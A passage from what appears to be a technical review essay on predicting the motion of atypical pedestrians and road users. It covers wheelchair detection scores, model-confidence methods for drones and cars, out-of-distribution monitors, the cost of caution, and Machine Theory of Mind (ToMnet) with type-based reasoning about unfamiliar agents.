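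A system can also predict motion without class labels, as in *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025). One version matched an earlier method although people had marked foreground and background in only 0.001% of its training data, compared with 1% for the earlier method. Leaving out class avoids errors from assuming that a wheelchair will behave like other wheelchairs, but it also discards useful information, such as that a person standing at the kerb may set off at any moment and a traffic cone won't.

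### Results for rare road users

One driving dataset does label wheelchairs. *Argoverse 2* (2023) has 26 classes for testing object detectors, including wheelchairs, strollers and dogs, and its first baseline did poorly on these rare classes. More recent detectors are much better overall. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection*, compare ten, and the one with the highest overall score gets these results, where 100 is perfect:

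| Class | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 75.9 |
| Bus | 49.5 |
| Stroller | 39.5 |
| Dog | 33.7 |
| Articulated bus | 24.0 |
| Wheelchair | 7.8 |

An older detector had a lower overall score but scored 17.1 on wheelchairs, more than twice as high as the newer one. A developer who picks the detector with the best average would get one that is worse at finding wheelchairs.

These scores measure detection, not prediction. A low score means that "wheelchair" is an unreliable label on which to base a prediction. The car may still detect a person in a wheelchair but classify her as a pedestrian, which could be good enough for safety.

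Researchers who study rare cases in motion prediction mostly define them by the movement rather than by who is moving. *AMD* (2025) notes that these cases are not labeled, so earlier methods often identified them by a model's largest errors, which vary from model to model. In *SAIL*'s (2026) tests, rival predictors tended to predict that a vehicle would brake smoothly, as most do, and responded late when its speed changed abruptly, which is similar to what happened with the Cruise car.

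More training data can help if they resemble the cases the predictor gets wrong. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) describes a method that finds the road users a predictor gets badly wrong, generates artificial traffic scenes around similar behaviour, and trains the predictor on them. This halved a measure of extreme errors. The developers in Treviranus's story instead added whatever examples of wheelchair users they could find. If they had searched for the model's failures, her friend would have been the first case to add. But a method like this can only use failures that somebody has recorded.

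### Would finer labels help?

If "pedestrian" is too coarse a class, it can be divided. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2025) did this at Waymo in *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models*, using a language model that can also read images. For each vehicle, they ask the model its type, whether it is an emergency vehicle, what its lights are signalling and what it will probably do in the next three seconds. For each pedestrian, they ask about small vehicles such as scooters and about the person's intention. One possible intention is "jaywalk", a goal that Uber's software lacked in Tempe. They feed the answers into an existing motion predictor, which learns how much weight to give them. This improved two different predictors.

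The questions still depend on the class the car has already assigned, and any answer outside a fixed list becomes a default value. For an unusual road user, the questions can therefore be the wrong ones, and an accurate answer can be replaced by the default.

A finer label can also make predictions worse. People on foot stop, turn round and step backwards, so a model that classes Treviranus's friend as a pedestrian should predict a fairly wide range of movements. Wheelchair users nearly all roll forward, so a model that learns this will predict a narrower range and rely more heavily on the label. Dividing the label again might help, and Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) have made a start in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification in Accessible Automated Vehicle Applications*. Existing datasets record only that a wheelchair is present, but the paper's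 467 images also record the type of chair and how its user propels it. The models tested did well on clean images and worse on heavily blurred ones. However, a car that can detect how Treviranus's friend propels her chair can probably also detect which way she is going, which is more useful for predicting her path.

"Toddler" has the opposite effect, because small children do things that adults rarely do. In August 2026, a two-year-old fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father, just as a Waymo car began to pull away from a stop sign. The car stopped about 13 feet away. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports that the father believes he prevented a collision by running in front of the car with a stroller, while Waymo says the car had already stopped. A two-year-old is much more likely than an adult to fall while crossing,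 so a car that recognises a toddler has good reason to wait until she has reached the other side.

The regulator appears to expect something like this. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the "young pedestrians" nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Waymo said that its car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before the impact, and that by its own model a human driver would have hit the child at 14 (The Washington Times, 2026). Classifying the child could not have helped while the SUV hid him or her. The useful evidence was the crossing guard, other children and double-parked cars at drop-off time, and a car can slow down in response to these without estimating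 anyone's age.

Age and disability are protected characteristics under British equality law, so whether a car should detect them at all is a legal question. In November 2019, twenty people from universities, industry and government met in York to discuss it. Their conclusions, in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Automated Vehicles & Discrimination* (2020), were mostly against detection. They thought the technology was not ready, and that relying on signs such as a wheelchair could make things worse because a car would sometimes misread them. They preferred accurate prediction of everyone's path, tested across diverse scenarios, and said that cars should become safer for everybody instead of singling out particular people for better protection.

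The point about technology is out of date, because language models can now answer questions of this kind from a camera image. The point about unreliable signs has held up better, given a score of 7.8 for wheelchairs. Preferring accurate prediction assumes that accurate predictions are available, but path prediction is least accurate for people who move unusually, and an average over all pedestrians will hide this. The workshop's call for diverse tests is therefore the more useful part of its advice.

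Moura also raises an objection about the data that finer labels require. Disabled people already face more surveillance than others, and records of their disabilities can expose them to discrimination. Moura still wants datasets to identify disabled people accurately, because otherwise nobody can find out whether a system works worse for them. Moura opposes using artificial data instead, a position that would limit the method of generating rare scenes.

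Developers may not think of all the missing cases themselves. For *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility*, Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 1,272 people looking at driving scenarios. Participants consistently overlooked people with reduced mobility, even though most said they valued fairness and diversity. A laboratory experiment with data scientists supported the result. Where people look is only indirect evidence of what they would put in a training set, but it is a reason to involve wheelchair users in choosing the tests, as the researchers recommend.

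Much of the conflict over privacy is about the labels that cars assign to strangers on the street. A test set can avoid this because the people in it can agree to take part. Ahmed and colleagues made their wheelchair images for evaluation only and blurred the faces. A developer could record volunteers who move in unusual ways, including backwards, and check whether the car stops for them, without building a car that tries to identify disabled people.

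## A robot that tests whether its model fits the person in front of it

In the crashes in Tempe, San Francisco and Phoenix, the software seems to have kept predicting typical behaviour while the road user in front of it did something else. A robot can check for this kind of mismatch. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small drone that keeps a running estimate, called model confidence, of how well its model fits the person it is watching. When the person moves in a way to which the model gave a low probability, the estimate falls and the drone prepares for a wider range of movements, without having to work out what the person is doing instead.

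### Confidence as a number

The drone's model treats anyone in the room as a walker heading for a known spot, and assumes that walkers mostly take the direct route. For each step a woman could take, it calculates a value Q, which is minus the length of the step and minus the distance that would then remain to her goal. A step that makes her total route a metre longer therefore has a Q one lower than the best step. The probability that she takes step u from position x is

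P(u | x) ∝ exp(β × Q(x, u))

where exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. If β is zero, every step is equally likely. The larger β is, the more the probability concentrates on the most direct step.

Baker and colleagues used a number like this to set how efficiently people move, and researchers usually call it the rationality coefficient. But people can look irrational simply because the model leaves something out, such as an obstacle or a second destination. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat a low β as a fault in the model and not in the person, and they estimate it while the person walks. The drone keeps a list of about ten possible values of β with a probability for each, and applies Bayes' rule to the list after every step:

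new P(β) ∝ P(observed step | β) × old P(β)

In an invented example, a person can only go straight ahead or make a detour, the detour is worth 2 less, and β is either 3 or 0.1. If β is 3, the probability of a detour is exp(−6)/(1 + exp(−6)), or about 0.25%. If β is 0.1, it is exp(−0.2)/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 45%, which is about 180 times as likely. If the robot starts out 90% sure that β is 3, seeing a single detour lowers that to about 5%.

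| Steps seen | Probability that β is 3 | Probability that the next step is a detour | Probability that the next four steps are all direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| One detour | 5% | 43% | 13% |
| One detour, then five direct steps | 49% | 23% | 53% |
| One detour, then nine direct steps | 91% | 4% | 91% |

The last column shows why the predicted region widens. Before the detour, the robot could plan around a nearly straight line. Afterwards, it has to leave room on both sides, and the further ahead it predicts, the more room it needs.

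Confidence falls in one step and takes nine to recover, because a direct step is only 1.8 times as likely under the high value of β as under the low one. The real system also moves the probabilities slightly back towards equality between updates, so that older steps count for less. This adjustment prevents any value of β from getting stuck at a probability of zero.

The drone can estimate β and the person's goal together, which helps when the true goal is missing from the drone's list. If no listed goal explains the person's steps, the estimate of β falls for every goal, and the forecast becomes uncertain instead of confidently wrong.

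### The quadcopter and the coffee spill

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups, then replayed each walk while a simulated four-rotor drone flew across the same room. The drone's planner assumed a top speed of 0.25 metres per second in each direction, about a quarter of walking pace, so it had to keep clear of people early instead of dodging at the last moment. It rejected any path on which the probability of a collision exceeded 1% at any point. The researchers compared their method with two drones whose β was fixed, one with high confidence in its model of the person (β = 10) and one with low confidence (β = 0.05).

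In the first set-up, people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about. All three versions of the drone kept similar distances and took similar times, so estimating β did no harm when the model was right. The second set-up added a coffee spill that people walked around and the drone didn't know about. In the paper's illustrated example, the always confident drone did not change course and came dangerously close to the person. Over all the walks, the drone that estimated β generally stayed further from people than the other two and reached its destination sooner. In the third set-up, people visited two known goals and then returned to their starting point, which was not on the drone's list of goals. All three versions kept similar distances, but the drone that estimated β was several seconds faster.

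The always unsure drone got closer to people near the spill than the adaptive one did, which is surprising because one would expect it to be slow but safe. The 1% threshold may partly explain this. The drone had to stay out of a square 0.3 metres wide centred on the person, in a room 3.66 metres wide. If the person is equally likely to be anywhere in that room, the chance that she is in any given square of that size is only about 0.7%, which is below the threshold. The planner enlarges the square to allow for the drone's steering errors, which raises the figure, but a very vague forecast can still spread the probability so thinly that a fixed threshold has little effect.

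The demonstration was small, with one walker at a time, and the recorded people could not respond to the simulated drone. The team also flew a real quadcopter around a person. The planner applies the 1% limit only to the riskiest single moment, so the combined risk over the whole flight can exceed 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to make up for it.

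### From a room to the road

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) adds a measure of model confidence to Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts how nearby drivers will steer and accelerate. Each forecast is a bell curve. When a driver takes an action that had a low predicted probability, the method widens the curve by up to nearly six times. It then calculates everywhere the driver could reach in the next three seconds, and the automated car brakes if its path enters that area.

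The test used two scenes from a driving dataset, with the automated car approaching an intersection at 21 metres per second (47 mph). In one, another driver began a U-turn from the rightmost lane. Using model confidence, the automated car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped in time. Without it, the car detected the danger 10 metres before the line. Full braking from that speed takes about 22 metres, so the automated car ended up in the middle of the intersection and hit the other car.

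In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign. Trajectron++ had predicted that this driver would wait, basing its forecast for the individual on the group of waiting cars nearby. Confidence in that forecast collapsed at the driver's first movement. The robot car detected the danger at 48 metres with model confidence, but only at 6 metres without it, which was again too late to avoid a crash.

Nakamura and Bansal chose these scenes because such manoeuvres are rare in the data, and they tuned the lowest value of β by hand until the car was safe in both. The results show that the method can prevent a crash, but not how often it would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

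False alarms are the main concern of a newer group of methods, which watch a predictor's errors and raise an alarm when these change. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that errors in normal driving already come in two kinds, small ones in steady traffic and large ones in complicated scenes. A detector with one threshold for both will either miss real trouble on the highway or sound constantly in town. Theirs first estimates which kind of error is normal at the moment. It then updates a running total S:

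new S = max(0, old S + ln(P(error | unusual) / P(error | normal)))

An error that fits unusual driving raises the total, S, and one that fits normal driving lowers it, though never below zero. A single bad prediction therefore has little effect, but a run of them pushes S past the threshold. In simulations where traffic switched between the two kinds, as it does in cities, the delay before an alarm was 11.2 time steps, compared with 18.7 for a detector that ignored the difference.

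Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, describe a successor that doesn't need a description of the unusual behaviour in advance. They argue that such a monitor is necessary because a failing predictor often keeps producing plausible paths, and its stated uncertainty does not rise. But when set to catch 95% of unusual cases, the monitor also flags 24% of normal ones on highways and 39% in unstructured city traffic, where pedestrians are most common.

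The robot also needs a way to respond to an alarm, which the 2025 paper leaves to future work. One option is to fall back on an older forecast. The system in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) discards body poses that look unfamiliar. Its motion predictor might need 50 valid poses in a row, so discarding 5% of them would leave it without a forecast 92% of the time. It fills the gaps from its previous forecast, which affects its safety guarantee. The robot then relies on an old forecast just when someone may have started to do something new. Lowering β has the advantage of responding automatically, by widening the forecast.

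### What one number leaves out

A low β does not show why the model fails. Someone who walks towards a door that isn't on the robot's list of destinations may be predictable after a few steps, but a robot that only lowers its confidence will keep treating almost every direction as possible. If a pedestrian turns towards an unexpected café, the guide robot escorting them in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) treats this as a change of goal and updates the probability of each destination. This gives a much more precise forecast, provided that the new destination is on the list.

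A longer list helps with this but makes a missing item harder to notice. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the same test to a robot arm that learns from people who push it. In their example, a person wants the arm to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's list of possible preferences includes nothing about distance from the table. Since no preference on the list explains the push, β is low for all of them. The researchers warn that with a richer list, some wrong preference will often explain a single push fairly well, and the robot will treat the rest as noise. The robot may then need many more corrections to detect that something is missing.

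Fisac and colleagues also assume that people ignore the robot. Real pedestrians step aside for it, and doing so departs from the forecast as much as walking into its path. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect in a simulated roundabout, where a safety monitor took over from the automated car's planner whenever a collision seemed possible. When the monitor tracked confidence in its driver model but the model ignored drivers' reactions to the car, a cooperative driver looked unpredictable, so confidence stayed low. The monitor's override rate was 24.7, about the same as the 23.3 for a monitor that guarded against any move the driver could physically make. The rate fell to 4.7 once the model included drivers' reactions.

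Tian and colleagues also tested a car that modeled the driver's reactions but didn't track model confidence. It predicted that a distracted driver would make room, and it collided in 25% of runs. With both features, the car never collided, because its confidence in the model dropped when the driver failed to respond, and it went back to preparing for everything the driver might do.

In *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026), a robot estimates from each pedestrian's movements whether that person is responding to it, and takes a more direct route near those who are. "Responds to robots" is still a type label, but the robot infers it from the individual's behaviour and can revise it. The estimates were right about 85% of the time in simulated crowds. The robot's paths were 17% shorter than those of a version that always assumed nobody would react, but it collided in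 about 4.0% of runs instead of 1.6%, averaged over the five kinds of crowd tested. A robot trained only on people who make room collided in 40% of runs among pedestrians who didn't.

Wide forecasts can also stop a robot altogether, which the thesis *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* calls the freezing robot problem. In a complex enough crowd, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, although a safe path usually exists. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, ran a faster version of the 2018 method on a wheeled robot among up to five people. The forecasts filled most of the free space, and the robot became too cautious.

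To fix this, Lu and colleagues gave fast movement a probability of almost zero for anyone the camera detected standing still. This resembles Uber's rule that unknown objects stay where they are, except that it applies to people the camera has seen standing still. It could still fail if someone suddenly starts moving. The team reports some near misses, which it attributes to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's behaviour.

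Stopping causes problems for other people too. *Walking with Robots* (2026) analyses video of an airport cleaning robot that stopped in the path of passengers, who couldn't tell whether it was waiting for them or about to move. They walked round it on both sides, and then it set off again. In a narrow corridor, stopping or keeping clear may not be safe. According to *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025), a planner with strict safety limits either found no path there or had a collision once it accounted for uncertainty about pedestrians.

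### When caution is worth its cost

How cautious a robot should be depends on what caution costs and what it prevents. Suppose that slowing down costs C whatever happens, and always prevents the harm. Carrying on costs nothing if all goes well and L if it doesn't. If the probability of harm is p, carrying on costs p × L on average, so slowing down is the better choice when p × L is greater than C, or

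p > C/L

If slowing down prevents the harm only half the time, the threshold doubles.

If L = 1,000 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.1%. The invented prior of 2% for a cyclist crossing the road is twenty times that. If every crossing would lead to a collision, the expected loss is 20 from carrying on and 1 from slowing down, so a car should slow down for every cyclist on that stretch. It can decide this from the label "cyclist" alone, without working out which cyclist is the unusual one.

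If C is 50, perhaps because the car would have to brake hard in fast traffic, the threshold is 5%. The 2% prior no longer justifies slowing down, so the decision depends on evidence about the individual. One sideways step raises the probability to 9% and the average loss from carrying on to about 93. This is more than C, so the car should now brake. It will brake in time only if it updates its estimate as soon as it sees the step.

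More data about a group can also make a system less cautious, which leaves the group's unusual members less protected. In the wheelchair example, the prior for backward movement fell from 8% to just under 0.1% as the number of recorded cases grew. With C = 1 and L = 1,000, a car would slow down at 8% but not at the later figure, which is just below the threshold for slowing.

The rule also lets us read a safety threshold as a judgement about how bad a collision is compared with the detour that avoids it. A limit of 1%, as in the quadcopter study, is right if a collision is 100 times as bad as the detour. Lu and colleagues' planner adds a penalty of 1,000 once the probability of a collision reaches 10%, and none below that. A 9% risk therefore adds no penalty, whereas under the rule above it would add 90.

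Training can set the ratio unintentionally. The training scheme in *TASC* (2026) penalised the robot as heavily for running out of time as for colliding. If waiting would make the robot run out of time, C equals L, and no collision risk below 100% justifies waiting. In simulation, the robot rarely ran out of time, but it collided in 17.4% of the runs that had ten pedestrians. The paper suggests that the most plausible causes are this scheme and simulated pedestrians who walked into the robot even when it had stopped. According to the paper, a temporary stop is the safer failure among real people.

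If a model leaves out the action a person is about to take, it sets p to zero, so p × L is zero however severe the harm would be. Model confidence helps once the person has made an unexpected move, as in the two-action example, where one detour raised the probability of another from 5% to 43%. Before there is anything to observe, caution has to come from the prior. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested this with a simulated vehicle and pedestrians hidden from its view. When the vehicle started with a zero probability that a pedestrian was there, it hit a hesitant pedestrian in 39.2% of runs. Starting at 20% made it slow down earlier, and the collision rate fell to 3.3%.

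## Machine Theory of Mind: a network that learns what to expect from a kind of agent

A system can learn its prior by watching many agents of the same kind, so nobody has to choose a starting probability. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network that does this, called ToMnet. The name comes from "theory of mind", the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants and intends, and to predict its actions from that.

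Earlier models, such as the one Baker and colleagues compared with their volunteers, used a rule that researchers had written for how agents choose their actions. ToMnet instead learns from examples what agents tend to do and how much to change a prediction after each new observation of a particular agent.

### How ToMnet works

The agents move through mazes of 11 by 11 squares, with random walls and four coloured objects. On each turn, an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Stepping on an object consumes it and ends the episode. During training, ToMnet receives recordings of one agent in several past mazes and has to predict what the same agent will do in a new one, then repeats the task with a different agent. The recordings have no labels, so ToMnet has to infer the kind of agent from its behaviour alone.

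A "character network" condenses the past episodes into a short list of numbers describing this agent. A "mental-state network" does the same for the current episode so far. A "prediction network" combines both summaries with the current state of the maze to calculate probabilities for the agent's next move, the objects it will consume and the squares it will visit.

If there are no past episodes, the character summary is all zeros. The prediction then depends on what the network learned from the whole training population, which works as a category-based prior. When there are past episodes, the summary adds evidence about the particular agent.

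### Random agents, and a network trained on the wrong species

Rabinowitz and colleagues call a population of similar agents a "species". Their first agents had no goals and ignored the maze, choosing among the five moves with fixed probabilities. In one species, nearly every agent repeated a single move almost all the time, though the move differed between agents. In another, most agents mixed their moves.

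On average, every move was equally common in both species, so the best prediction for an unknown agent was 20% for each move. The species differed in how much a single observation revealed. If an agent has made n moves, and k of them were to the left, Bayes' rule gives

P(next move is left) = (k + α) / (n + 5α)

where α is the number that defines the species, 0.01 for the repetitive one and 3 for the mixed one.

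| Moves seen, all to the left | Repetitive species | Mixed species |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 96% | 25% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 40% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 52% |

This is shrinkage again. The agent's own record gets a weight of n/(n + 5α), which after one move is 95% in the repetitive species and 6% in the mixed one. After training on 1,000 agents from a species, ToMnet made predictions that closely matched the formula's, although it had not been given the formula.

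A network trained on one species did worse on another because it had learned how much individuals vary in the first and applied that to the second. In the table, after a single move to the left, a network trained on repetitive agents predicts with near certainty that the next move will be the same. For an agent from the mixed species, the correct probability is 25%. A network trained on the mixed species makes the opposite mistake, predicting a 25% chance of another left move for an agent that nearly always goes left. Both networks make these errors even though they have the correct group average.

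Training on both species together solved this. With equal numbers of each species, Bayes' rule gives a 79% probability that an agent is repetitive if it makes two identical moves, and 5% if it makes two different ones. ToMnet learned to make this kind of inference without any information about which species an agent came from.

### Agents with a favourite object

The next agents had goals. Each strongly preferred one of the four objects, incurred a penalty of 0.01 per move, and took the best route. ToMnet received single moves from up to ten past episodes. With no past moves, it could not predict which object an agent preferred, but its predictions were still better than chance, because any agent of this species moves out of corners and takes the only object it can reach. As the number of past moves grew, its predictions shifted towards the individual agent's preferred object. Where walls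 left only one object within reach, it predicted that the agent would take that object regardless of the agent's preference.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave 20% of the agents a penalty of 0.5 per move. Since no object was worth more than 1, these agents generally went for the closest one. One past episode could be enough to identify an ordinary agent. If the agent had walked a long way to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in a new maze.

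A short walk to the nearest object is harder to interpret, because the agent may have been saving effort or its favourite may have been close by. If favourites are equally common and placed at random, an ordinary agent's favourite is the nearest object a quarter of the time. The probability that the agent is one of the 20% is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 50%. Accordingly, after such an episode ToMnet predicted the same object less confidently and gave more weight to whatever was close in the new maze.

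### How much an individual's record adds

For a harder test, the researchers trained neural networks to act as agents in the mazes, where each agent had to reach a marked square before consuming its favourite object. One species of agent was blind, another could see the 5 by 5 block of squares around it but had no memory, and a third had both sight and memory. ToMnet learned from 120 of these agents and then had to predict the behaviour of 120 others.

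The researchers measured its errors with parts of the network removed. Their scores are average logarithms, which convert into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that ToMnet gave to the move the agent really made:

| What ToMnet used, besides the current state of the maze | Probability given to the real next move |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| The current episode so far | 38% |
| Past episodes | 42% |
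| Both | 48% |
| Both, with past episodes from the wrong agent | 18% |

The first row is the population average for an agent in that position, and it beats the 20% from guessing. Evidence about the individual agent improves it considerably. Past episodes mattered most for predicting which object an agent would take. The error score for that prediction fell from 0.36 to 0.16 with past episodes alone, but only to 0.30 with the current episode alone.

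In the last row, the researchers shuffled the character summaries between agents, and the predictions were worse than guessing. A system that relies on personal histories and mixes up two people would make better predictions by using the average across people.

When forced to keep its summaries simple, the network also separated the sighted agents without memory into two clusters that the researchers had not known about, one following walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Blind agents' movements don't reveal their favourite object, and the network correctly left the part of their summary that described preferences at its starting value.

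### Agents that are wrong about the world

An agent with an ordinary goal may still look odd in its behaviour because it doesn't know something. Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to check whether children understand this. Somebody moves an object while its owner is away, and the child has to say where the owner will look for it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues used a maze to test whether ToMnet could predict how an agent acts on a false belief. The agent saw its favourite blue object, went to a marked square, and would then normally turn back to the object. Sometimes the objects changed places just as the agent arrived. If this happened within two squares, the agent saw it and was much less likely to turn back. If it happened further away, the agent headed for the old location. ToMnet predicted the same difference, even though its input showed the whole maze, including the object's new location.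 However, it wrongly predicted that distant changes would affect agents somewhat.

Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin doubt that this amounts to understanding beliefs. In *Evaluating Machine Theory of Mind* (in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), they describe a rebuilt version of ToMnet that also predicted agents accurately, including in a false-belief test. They attribute its success mainly to recognising patterns from its training, about 10% of which was false-belief cases.

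The original experiments partly answer this. A ToMnet trained without swaps produced qualitatively the same results, so it had not simply memorised the swaps. It had probably learned that agents respond to what is near them, which is enough to pass the test. That would be a pattern in Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin's sense, and it might not hold for an agent that learns about distant events in another way, such as being told.

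Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version of the network to report what agents believed. Its training data had to include the agents' actual beliefs, and the researchers acknowledge that this approach is unlikely to work outside such a simulation.

### Planning against a list of types

ToMnet's expectations are spread through its weights, so they are hard to read. The type-based method, which goes back to Harsanyi's types, stores its expectations as an explicit list of possible behaviours. An expert can write this list, or software can generate it or extract it from past data.

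ToMnet only observes other agents, whereas the system in the version Albrecht and colleagues study also chooses its own actions. It predicts how the interaction could continue after each action it could take, weights those futures by the current probabilities of the types, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. It also anticipates what it would learn, so it may choose an action partly because the response will show which type it faces.

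Even when the system's predictions become correct, it may never learn which type it faces. Suppose both types on its list cooperate as long as the system does. After the system defects, one type has a 10% chance per round of turning permanently hostile, and the other has a 50% chance. If the system always cooperates, it will predict either type perfectly but get no evidence about which one it faces.

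Bayes' rule failed in the earlier example because the player switched between types. To handle such players, Albrecht and colleagues tried adding the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them. This copes with switching but can be wrong about a player who doesn't switch. If one type always plays A, the other plays A half the time, and the real player always plays A, the probabilities of the two types settle at two thirds and one third. The system then predicts A with 83% probability, however many actions it observes.

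The choice of prior affected long-run payoffs in the 78 games, but the priors that helped most were not especially accurate. One prior favoured opponent types against which the system could earn a lot. This consistently raised the system's payoffs, even though the choice of prior did not affect which opponent it faced. Another favoured types that were good for the opponent, and raised the opponent's payoffs. A prior that favoured a random half of the types made no consistent difference.

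Albrecht and colleagues compare this to optimism. The system opens with moves that suit a profitable opponent and quickly adjusts if it is wrong. This is sensible in a game with at least 100 rounds, where a bad opening has little effect on the overall result. Choosing a prior for pedestrians this way would be dangerous, because a car may hit someone before it can adjust.

### When the true type is missing

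A system can still succeed at its task when its list of types is wrong. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the other player alternates left, right, left, right, and the system has to match that player's choice once. The list contains a type that always goes right and a type that repeats left, right, right. Both types are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" for the second move, so the system succeeds by that move at the latest.

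Now suppose the list contains only a type that goes right, left, right, left. The system always prepares for the opposite of what happens. It never completes the task, although before each move it calculates that it is about to succeed.

One remedy is to add a learning model to the list of types. This model has no fixed behaviour and adapts to whatever the player does. As its predictions become more accurate, its probability rises and the system starts to rely on it. Learning takes time, however, and the list was meant to avoid that delay.

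Another remedy is to test whether a type fits the player at all, not just whether it fits better than the others. In the check that Albrecht and colleagues added, the system scores how well the player's actions match a type's predictions, then generates artificial players of that type and scores them the same way. It rejects the type if the real player's score would be very unusual among the artificial ones. Unlike the drone's model confidence, this check evaluates each type in the list separately.

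When players ignored their opponent, the test's accuracy was often close to 100%. It was less reliable at rejecting wrong types when players adapted to each other, because the system could only test behaviour that its own actions had prompted. For example, if a car always gives way, it collects no data on how a driver would react if it didn't. Accuracy improved when the researchers made the system act randomly, which explores more of the other player's behaviour but would be unacceptable on a road.

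### An unusual agent or an ordinary mistake

When someone does something that no listed type would do, the list may be incomplete, or the person may have an ordinary goal and have made a mistake. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends the planning model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to allow for such mistakes. Its agents plan only a few steps ahead, as in the earlier model, but they can also briefly confuse a goal with a similar one or make a move they did not intend.

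They compared it with the standard model, which assumes that agents plan perfectly but that their individual moves are noisy. In one test, people watched an agent collect gems from behind locked doors, using keys that worked only once. The agent used its key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem, without fetching the other keys it needed, and got stuck. Viewers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened. At that moment, the standard model lowered the probability that the agent wanted the red gem and raised the probability that it wanted a yellow gem, the only one it could still reach. Because the model assumes that agents plan well, it treats a goal as unlikely once the agent has put it out of reach.

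In the other test, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", viewers inferred that it was trying to spell "pear". The standard model rated "reap" as more likely, which took fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Each test used 16 recordings. The full model's answers correlated with people's average answers at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks, better than any simpler model. The advantage came mainly from failed plans and misspellings. Simpler models did slightly better on slips in single moves and, with the blocks, on short-sighted plans, which took only a move or two to undo. The samples were small, with 18 and 27 people after exclusions.

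A model can agree with human judges and still be wrong about the agent, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their system on moves made by five real people. Three quarters of the way through the moves, the system ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases with the gems, where there were three possible goals, and in 73% with the blocks, where there were five.

A system that allows for mistakes can also misjudge atypical individuals by treating their deliberate actions as errors. The strangers who turn Adam's wheelchair round at crossings may be misjudging him in this way. Repeated observations help to distinguish deliberate actions from mistakes. Suppose that 1% of people have an unusual goal and make a certain odd move 90% of the time, while everyone else makes it by mistake 5% of the time. The probability that someone has the unusual goal is 15% after one odd move, 77% after two and 98% after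 three. A record of past episodes, like the one ToMnet's character network takes as input, can therefore protect such a person. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, so it fails for someone who keeps repeating the same one, such as a person who has always believed that "fiery" is spelled "firey".

### Unfamiliar partners since 2025

Much of the newer work comes from "ad hoc teamwork", which studies programs that cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. A common approach is to train a program with a varied population of partners, so that new partners will resemble some from training. According to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), programs trained this way often adapt little beyond their training partners, the same limit that ToMnet showed between species. The benchmark tests programs that adapt from the history of the interaction,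 without retraining, in a task where two agents prepare and deliver changing recipes.

The training objective may be part of the problem. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PADiff* that maximising a single average score often makes a program settle on one dominant way of cooperating, even where several would work. Their method keeps several ways available and uses predictions about the teammate to choose between them. *RecBayes* (2025) is designed to adapt to a team without ever having direct access to the full state of the environment or to its teammates' actions, whereas ToMnet received the whole maze and every move.

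ToMnet's approach is still in use. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a similar network observes a partner in the cooking game Overcooked and estimates the probability of intentions such as picking up an onion. People can read its predictions, unlike ToMnet's. But the researchers define the intentions in advance for each game, so the missing-type problem returns when a partner intends something they didn't include.

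Partners may also have different goals. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out that most earlier research gave all teammates the same reward and varied only their style of play. A program trained on such teams has never played with a partner that didn't want to help, so its prior for meeting one could be close to zero.

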